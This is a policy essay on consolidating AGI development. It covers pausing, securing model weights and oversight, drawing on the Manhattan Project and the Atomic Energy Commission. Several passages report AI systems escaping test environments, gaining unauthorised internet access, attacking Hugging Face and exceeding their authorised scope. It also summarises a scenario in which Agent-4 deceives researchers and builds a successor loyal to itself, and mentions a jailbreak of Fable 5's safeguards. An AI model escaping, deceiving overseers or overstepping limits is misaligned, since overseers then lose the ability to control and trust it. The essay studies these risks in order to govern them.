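Even a project with a year to spare might not pause. The Manhattan Project did not pause when it lost its original reason to hurry. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, the Allied intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project went on to test its first bomb on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

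Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Historians generally count him as the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, a 1985 memoir in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled that security officers had a file accusing him of spying, and that he agreed to say he was leaving out of concern for his wife in Poland, so his colleagues didn't hear his actual argument when it might have influenced them.

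Leo Szilard had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the German threat seriously in 1939. On 17 July 1945, he and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman. They argued that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on the United States, and asked him not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they did not ask him to stop the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it.

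The historical record suggests several reasons why the work continued. Japan had become a target before the news about Germany arrived. The committee that supervised the project discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet in May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. The project had also become very expensive. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching two billion dollars with no assurance of success. Rotblat recalled four decades later that Groves had said in 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, but his memory is the only evidence for the remark. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

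An AGI project could acquire new purposes in the same way. If China fell far behind, the project's sponsors might still want AGI for military advantage, economic growth or a return on their spending. The comparison is limited because stopping in 1944 would have meant giving up a weapon in the middle of a war, and nobody was proposing a short break to make the bomb safer for the people building it. An AGI project's leaders would have a more selfish reason to stop if they had evidence that their own system might turn on them.

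A project also can't plan a pause around any part of its lead that it doesn't know about. German officials had decided against a large-scale bomb effort in 1942, so for more than two years the Americans were much further ahead than they realised. An intelligence service that overestimates China's progress would shorten any pause, even if everyone in charge wanted one.

### The same project with two different decisions

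*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how much could depend on one decision. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads a Chinese competitor by only a couple of months when its researchers find troubling but inconclusive evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings at that point.

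In one ending, the committee continues with a few quick fixes, largely because China is so close. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 itself, and by 2030 AI systems have killed nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who catch it deceiving them. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds more transparent systems from an older model. To protect OpenBrain's lead during this work, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give it most of the compute of trailing American companies, raising its share of the world's total from 20 per cent to 50. This increase would be worth nearly five months by the tenfold-a-year calculation. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

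The two endings start with the same leading project, evidence and Chinese competitor, so consolidation doesn't explain why the committee slows down in only one of them. In the slowdown ending, consolidation happens because the committee has decided to slow down and needs to make up for the delay. The race ending was written first, and the other was added to depict a more hopeful outcome as well. A story can't show which decision is more likely, but this one does show how a committee could talk itself out of stopping when the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous and technical and the rival's progress is easy to understand.

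### What competing developers did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both briefly paused part of their work in 2026, so competition does not make pausing impossible.

| Developer | Dates in 2026 | What it paused or delayed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At least ten days after the announcement |
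| Anthropic | Disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in July, when agents broke out of one of its tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. The company continued smaller training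 runs, moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, and kept many Astra jobs paused until it could move them too. It said the cost and delay were great. The new monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The September pause was broader but shorter. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents had found ways to reach the live internet. Reuters, citing The Wall Street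 Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2.

Amodei says Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger and that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for its model weights. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

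Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows its original schedule, and only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The post takes this as good reason to believe that a delay really occurred, though not that the dates are reliable. It also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the company kept releasing products while pre-training was delayed.

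There is little evidence on whether rivals used these gaps. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that the companies had made no formal agreement to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause. During Anthropic's own delay in November, OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon was drawing strong early reviews. These releases show that rivals did not stop, but they are poor evidence that anyone sped up, since companies do most of the work on a model well before its release.

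A longer delay earlier in the year is a better guide to how much ground a developer loses by pausing. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, four months was a serious competitive setback, while pauses of a few weeks were manageable even among close competitors. None of the 2026 training pauses came close to the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

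Formal commitments moved in the opposite direction. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a safety policy that dropped its unconditional pledge to pause and made stopping depend on a significant lead over its competitors. This condition closely resembles the argument for a single project, since a project with no close rival would meet it. But the November delay shows that a company can pause without being bound to. Anthropic gave up an assurance that it would stop even when stopping would hurt the company, which is when a pledge matters most.

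OpenAI's leadership shows the same mixture. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance when he announced the August measures. He had also signed a public letter asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

### Slowing down together instead of merging

That letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared in July, and its website lists 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

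Amodei proposed a fuller plan on 12 September. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to verify its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of agreement between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

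Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Existing protections for joint research cover it only in part. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (7 October 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) says Amodei's own request was for "narrow" exemptions, but argues that a slowdown would freeze competition and protect the two largest developers.

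Antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption for cooperation on AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would shut out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for safety cooperation and invited laboratories to bring him their concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said companies need no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

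The officials may be right about shared safety research, but that doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate a slowdown. Woodward's example of safe cooperation was a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that this policy doesn't necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it, and these are the agreements that would change the race. The White House accord doesn't limit the pace of development, so it doesn't replace what the companies were asking permission to do, though Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in Townhall that it should end their request altogether. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

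A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective way to slow down. The magazine objects that heavy rules would favour large, established companies over new ones. This is a fair concern about any slowdown, but a merger would be worse for new companies because it would close the frontier to them completely.

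By the end of November, Amodei had turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlines a law that would include audits, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors. According to Tech Trenches, he wants every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own capability research. The difference gives some idea of how much longer the company thinks it can wait when its competitors must wait too.

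OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal within hours, calling for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. Others would wait for clearer evidence of danger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. They recommend setting thresholds in advance for dangerous automation of AI research, and encouraging any company that crosses one to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

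A common limit and a merger both need political support that Washington had not given by early December 2026. A merged project would be easier to pause because only its leaders would have to agree. But fewer people would then make the decision, and they may have been chosen because they promised to win.

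## Protecting the model from theft

A project can't use its lead to work on safety if a rival steals the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, explains that the weights are an attractive target because they are the product of all the compute, data and research that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the stolen weights, a thief would also need only the model's design and enough chips to run it. The design is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might infer it from them. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

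A criminal group that could never train a frontier model could run a stolen one without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. A rival state could use a stolen model to catch up. If China is six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, stealing the leading American developer's weights would close that gap almost at once. China would still need its own chips to run many copies and train a successor.

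### The five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Skilled individuals, capable groups on low-priority work |
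| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Major criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | Most state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets such a state wants most |

The specialists largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

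Later assessments place the companies well short of that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and disloyal employees but not states. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* argues that neither Anthropic nor its competitors seem on track to protect their weights from state-level thieves by 2027, and points out that all the companies' safety policies leave room to abandon costly security plans. *Implications of the AI security gap* estimates that the companies are at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5. These are outsiders' judgements, and they are hard to check because companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences private. Some groundwork for SL5 has begun, including the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements for AI data centres whose first revision appeared in May 2026.

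### What a merger would do for security

In their Forethought comparison, Hadshar and Davidson give two main reasons to expect a single project to be more secure. First, it would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. Second, it would have more money than any one company and closer access to the government's best protection, including counterintelligence agencies.

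A project without commercial customers would also be easier to secure. For SL5, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve users. It says developers need more research before they can protect those copies to the same standard. A government laboratory that sold nothing could avoid this problem. The narrow variant of a single project, in which several companies fine-tune its models and sell access, would lose much of this advantage. If the companies received the weights, each would be another place to steal them from.

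Merging could also make theft more likely. A thief would gain more from a project that held all of America's best work, so Hadshar and Davidson expect stronger attacks, which might also come earlier, before the project had finished building its defences. The exposure also depends partly on size, because every employee is someone a foreign service might recruit and every building needs guarding. A national project much larger than the companies it replaced could have more weak points than all of them combined.

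Government protection doesn't require a merger either. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several projects, though they say they are not security experts. It could protect them itself, or set a high standard and leave companies to pay for meeting it, since the profits from AGI would give them a strong incentive to comply. *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that companies can't protect their internal models alone and that the government should work with them.

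In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to protect AI models from theft, drawing on seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest is a law covering every developer of high-risk models, with inspections, government teams that test the defences, and the power to suspend a developer's operations. They rate it high for both security and compliance, but expect it to burden the industry most. A scheme tied to government contracts wouldn't cover companies that don't want the contracts, and an industry-run certificate would probably set a lower standard to attract companies. The fourth option, voluntary cooperation with the government, would improve security only in some areas. These ratings are judgements by analogy, since nobody has yet run such a regime for AI.

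A strict common standard would also remove a reason for companies to neglect security. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that state-proof security would slow research considerably, including safety research, so a company that adopted it alone would lose ground to its competitors. A shortage of people may be the harder problem. Five isolated facilities would need roughly five sets of guards, vetted engineers and specialists with experience of foreign intelligence services. If the government can supply only one or two good sets, a single project could reach a level of security that five companies couldn't.

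### How many chances a thief gets

Suppose five projects each face an independent 10 per cent risk of theft over some period. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If any of the five models would be equally dangerous in a thief's hands, a single project is safer only if its own risk is below 41 per cent. A single project with a 40 per cent risk, four times that of each of the five, would therefore be slightly safer.

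If only theft of the leading project's model matters, the other four projects add no danger, and a single project is safer only if its risk of theft is below 10 per cent. The right threshold depends on what the thief wants and how close together the developers are. Terrorists seeking help with a weapon might settle for any model above a certain level of capability. A state trying to catch up would prefer the leader's model, but if China were six months behind the leader, stealing from a company two months behind would still gain it four months. So when developers are close together, the threshold is well above 10 per cent even for theft by a state, and it falls towards 10 per cent as the leader's advantage grows.

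Assuming that the projects' risks are independent favours the case for merging. Several developers may rent space from the same cloud company, buy the same chips and use the same software, so one flaw could expose them all. Suppose the chance of a shared failure is 5 per cent, and each project also has a 5.3 per cent chance of a failure of its own. Each project's total risk is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one theft among the five drops from 41 per cent to about 28 per cent. If every failure were shared, that chance would be 10 per cent, and five projects would be no riskier than one. A merged project that kept the same suppliers would still face the shared 5 per cent risk, however good its own security was.

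The risk of theft also depends on the number of attempts. RAND estimates the feasibility of a single operation, and notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. Suppose each of the five projects faces ten independent attempts, each with about a 1 per cent chance of success, which gives the original 10 per cent per project. If thieves redirect all 50 attempts at one merged project with the same defences, its risk is 41 per cent, the same as the chance of at least one theft across the five separate projects. Defences that halve the chance per attempt would bring this down to 23 per cent, but if the richer target also drew twice as many attempts, the risk would return to 41 per cent. A merger therefore reduces the risk only if thieves make fewer attempts in total or the merged project has better defences.

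### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

Soviet intelligence infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was secret and under military control. *History is not known until the bodies are buried* (2020) counts at least four Soviet agents at Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team, gave the Soviets the most. He passed on a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions, information about enriching uranium, and figures they could use to estimate the size of the American stockpile. Hall, the project's youngest scientist at 19, described the same bomb and ways of purifying plutonium. According to *Spies who spilled atomic bomb secrets*, in Smithsonian Magazine, he sent vital secrets before Fuchs did.

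Fuchs began spying in 1942, while working on the British bomb project. British officers first questioned him about it in December 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on 29 August, and he confessed the following month. According to The New York Review of Books, a Soviet message decoded years after the theft first led security agencies to him. Hall was never prosecuted. Pruitt writes for History.com that Hall's role became public when the government released the decoded messages in the mid-1990s, about half a century after he spied.

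Most estimates of the time the spies saved the Soviet bomb project are around one to two years. Georgy Flerov, the physicist who had urged Stalin to start the project, told an interviewer that it was "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), though he had an obvious interest in crediting Soviet scientists. *Klaus Fuchs*, an article in History Revealed, calls two years a conservative estimate for Fuchs alone, and an article from the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for the spies who acted out of political conviction. Fuchs himself thought his information could have saved at least one year. His biographer, Frank Close, judges that this information formed the basis of the Soviet project, as reported in The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*.

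Research since the Soviet archives opened casts doubt on any exact figure. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, didn't fully trust his spies or his scientists. He used the stolen information mainly to check the scientists' results, and they often repeated the work anyway. The pace also depended heavily on the supply of uranium, which stolen documents couldn't provide.

Stolen AI weights would be more useful to a thief than a stolen bomb design was to the Soviets, because weights are close to the finished product. The Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a state with stolen weights could run the model as soon as it had suitable chips. Chips might limit the thief as uranium limited the Soviets, but they would affect how many copies it could run more than how soon it could start.

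A single government-run project can lose its central secrets to a determined state without noticing, as happened at Los Alamos. We can't tell from that case whether several competing bomb projects would have leaked more or less. American intelligence agencies have also suffered severe breaches in recent years, as RAND points out, so government security doesn't guarantee protection today either.

An AGI project run by a group of governments would depend on the security of every member with access to its secrets, as British and American work on the atomic bomb did. In September 1941, Soviet intelligence learned of the two countries' interest in a bomb, probably from a spy in London, according to a US Department of Energy history. This was almost a year before the Army created the organisation that ran the Manhattan Project.

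Fuchs and Hall stole know-how, which is harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a researcher can give away some important methods in a brief conversation. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. Keeping out the most capable states might also require isolated sites, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, some of which could take years to prepare. One of the better arguments for a merger is that teams inside one project could share their findings freely and so have less reason to race. Compartmentalisation would restrict that sharing, but without it a single spy could steal more.

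### Most thieves, and the most capable one

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and they don't know which effect would be larger. They are more confident when they consider China separately from other thieves. Better defences would put the weights beyond the reach of many criminals, terrorists and smaller states, however much those groups wanted them. China is among the most capable potential thieves, and the race gives it an especially strong motive. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect consolidation to do more to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China from getting it.

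This makes the security argument stronger for someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals or terrorists than for someone who wants a single project because it could pause without being overtaken. Only a few states could use stolen weights to overtake the leader during a pause, and they are the thieves a merger is least likely to stop. If one of them stole undetected, as the Soviets did for years, the project might pause for months, wrongly believing it still had its lead. A state that failed to steal the weights might turn to sabotage instead.

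## Regulating one developer instead of several

Speed limits, pauses and security standards all depend on an overseer that can find out what developers are doing and make them comply. Merging the developers into one project would make it easier to find out what they are doing. Five companies keep separate records and design their own tests. An overseer with 50 inspectors could put ten in each company, or all 50 in a single project, where they would get to know the systems far better. They would probably still have to visit several data centres, since a project of that size is unlikely to fit on one site.

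A single project would leave no domestic developer outside the rules. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage, because a government project could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing without worrying that the developer with the weakest safeguards would pull ahead. Responsibility would also be clearer, because a single project has one director. When one company trains a model, another hosts it and a third adapts it, each can blame the others for a failure.

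The overseer would hesitate to suspend the only developer unless the evidence was overwhelming, because doing so would stop the country's frontier research. If there were five developers, it could suspend one while the others continued that research, and customers could switch to another developer. The overseer of a single developer could halt one model or training run instead, but this does little good if the fault lies in how the whole project is managed.

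A regulator would have fewer places to find expertise if there were only one project. With several companies, an inspector who offends one can still work for another, and the regulator can hire from one company to examine another. With a single project, nearly every expert on frontier training works there, used to work there or would like to. If the government runs the project, the developer and the regulator may also both answer to the president.

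### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has previously made one agency responsible for both promoting a technology and regulating its safety. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to control the country's nuclear weapons and materials. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to build reactors and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from its hazards.

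The two jobs soon came into conflict. In June 1956 the AEC's own advisory committee on reactor safety warned that it didn't have enough information to be sure that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld the committee's letter from the public and issued a construction permit in August. The following year Congress required the committee to publish its reports. Part of Fermi 1's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

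A larger dispute concerned emergency core cooling. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes while the fuel keeps producing heat, even after the chain reaction stops. An emergency system then has to flood the core before the fuel melts. By 1967 experts had concluded that a molten core in one of the large new reactors might break through the containment building, so public safety depended heavily on this system. Nobody had tested such a system at full scale. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested a small, electrically heated model. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of the water ran out through the break.

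The model differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the tests didn't prove that real systems would fail. But they cast doubt on the calculations the AEC relied on to issue licences. In June 1971 the AEC adopted interim standards without first inviting public comment, and it kept licensing reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics challenged the standards, which led to hearings that ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Under cross-examination, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the standards too.

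The AEC's structure had made those doubts harder to resolve. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, also controlled the budget for safety research, and he favoured work on a new type of reactor over tests of the existing ones. The regulatory staff depended on the promotional side for evidence. Congress did little to check the AEC, because the committee that oversaw it shared its enthusiasm. Alvin Weinberg, who was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory until he lost the post in 1973, recalled in his memoir that Chet Holifield, a leading member of the committee, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

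The AEC tightened the standards at the end of that year. In 1974 the Energy Reorganization Act abolished the agency and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and for development to another agency. Tests that began in 1978 on a small working reactor suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the AEC's cautious calculations had predicted. The AEC may have been right about the equipment, but it had been slow to find out, and few of its critics trusted it. An AGI project that similarly delayed safety tests might not have several years to run them later.

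Separating the two roles helped but didn't fully solve the problem. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook survived at the NRC. The 1974 law also left the safety of nuclear weapons plants to the agency that ran them. These plants are a closer parallel to a government AGI project than commercial reactors are, because they were secret, state-owned and under military pressure to produce. They had no independent safety overseer until Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them.

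### Making oversight bind a government in a hurry

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed design would give the overseers of an AGI project much more power than that. A government that wanted AGI quickly could still get around each part of the design, though Congress could block some of those workarounds in advance.

She wants staff to report a dangerous capability well before it reaches the level that requires a pause, so that leaders have time to act. But the reports would go to the project's leaders, auditors and risk team, who might all be working to the same deadline. Congress could require that a committee with security clearance receive the reports at the same time. It could also have the project's permission to scale up lapse whenever a report is late, so that withholding bad news would delay the project.

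Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated contact. That contact would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run halted would take approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the last word. The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints:

- before pre-training;
- between pre-training and post-training;
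- before using a new model internally;
- before giving a model access to more systems, data or computing power.

Before each step, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is acceptably safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. This favours caution because the project stops if the board is divided or the team can't make its case. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that watertight safety cases for very advanced models will be possible by the time the project can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely.

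A government in a hurry could respond by accepting weaker safety cases. The NRC requires reactor designs to show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years, but nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI system anywhere near as confidently. Control over money would be harder to evade. Congress could release funds for each large training run only after the board had certified it, and federal officials break the law if they spend money that Congress hasn't made available. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order an immediate halt. The statute would also need to prevent the president from ordering a restart.

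She suggests appointing the board's members under the same rules as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members with proven expertise, no more than three of them from the same party. Members would still be vulnerable to dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC, who said he was given no cause. A month earlier, Trump had ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect such officials. One defence would be to bar temporary appointees and suspend all approvals whenever the board lacked enough confirmed members to vote, so that a president who emptied the board would halt the project rather than free it from oversight.

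Internal audit has the same weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office would be better protected because it works for Congress and the president can't dismiss its head, though it would need to hire people who understand frontier AI.

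The team that estimates the chance of catastrophe would not decide how to respond, but it should be able to send its estimates directly to the board and Congress. The AGI project's leaders could attach their objections but not edit the estimates. Without this direct channel, leaders could withhold the estimates, as the AEC did with a study of reactor accidents. In 1964 and 1965, Brookhaven National Laboratory updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that one could kill as many as 45,000 people. The AEC didn't publish the results, which came out only in 1973.

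The design also includes a dissent channel modelled on an NRC procedure. Three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would review a technical objection and try to resolve the dispute as well as record it. A representative could argue the case so that the dissenter stayed anonymous. Existing law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to demonstrate when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Dissenters would have to be able to appeal outside the project for the channel to constrain it under pressure. The protection would also have to cover security clearances, because losing one can end a career in classified work.

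### The suspension of Fable 5

No American AI developer was subject to anything like this system in 2026. The government's strongest intervention began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users' access to both models.

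The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology and another that concerns military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives only the answers, not the weights. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law didn't cover it.

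The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had since trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, which Anthropic says include giving the government early access to its most capable new models.

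The government could act this fast partly because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products stayed available throughout. Anthropic also used competitors' models to gather evidence, testing the disputed findings on GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The episode is a poor precedent for good oversight. The department announced no standard that Anthropic had broken, and Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Relations were already bad because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) warns that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

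The order also restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. Such an order would not affect a government project with no outside customers. The project's overseer would need authority over training and internal use, where Hastings-Woodhouse places most of her checkpoints.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September covers more developers but compels none of them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Several of these layers resemble parts of Hastings-Woodhouse's design, but each company chooses its own auditor, and its directors work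 for shareholders. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. CNA reported that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed can watch training, question staff and examine how a company uses models internally. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release couldn't have caught the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

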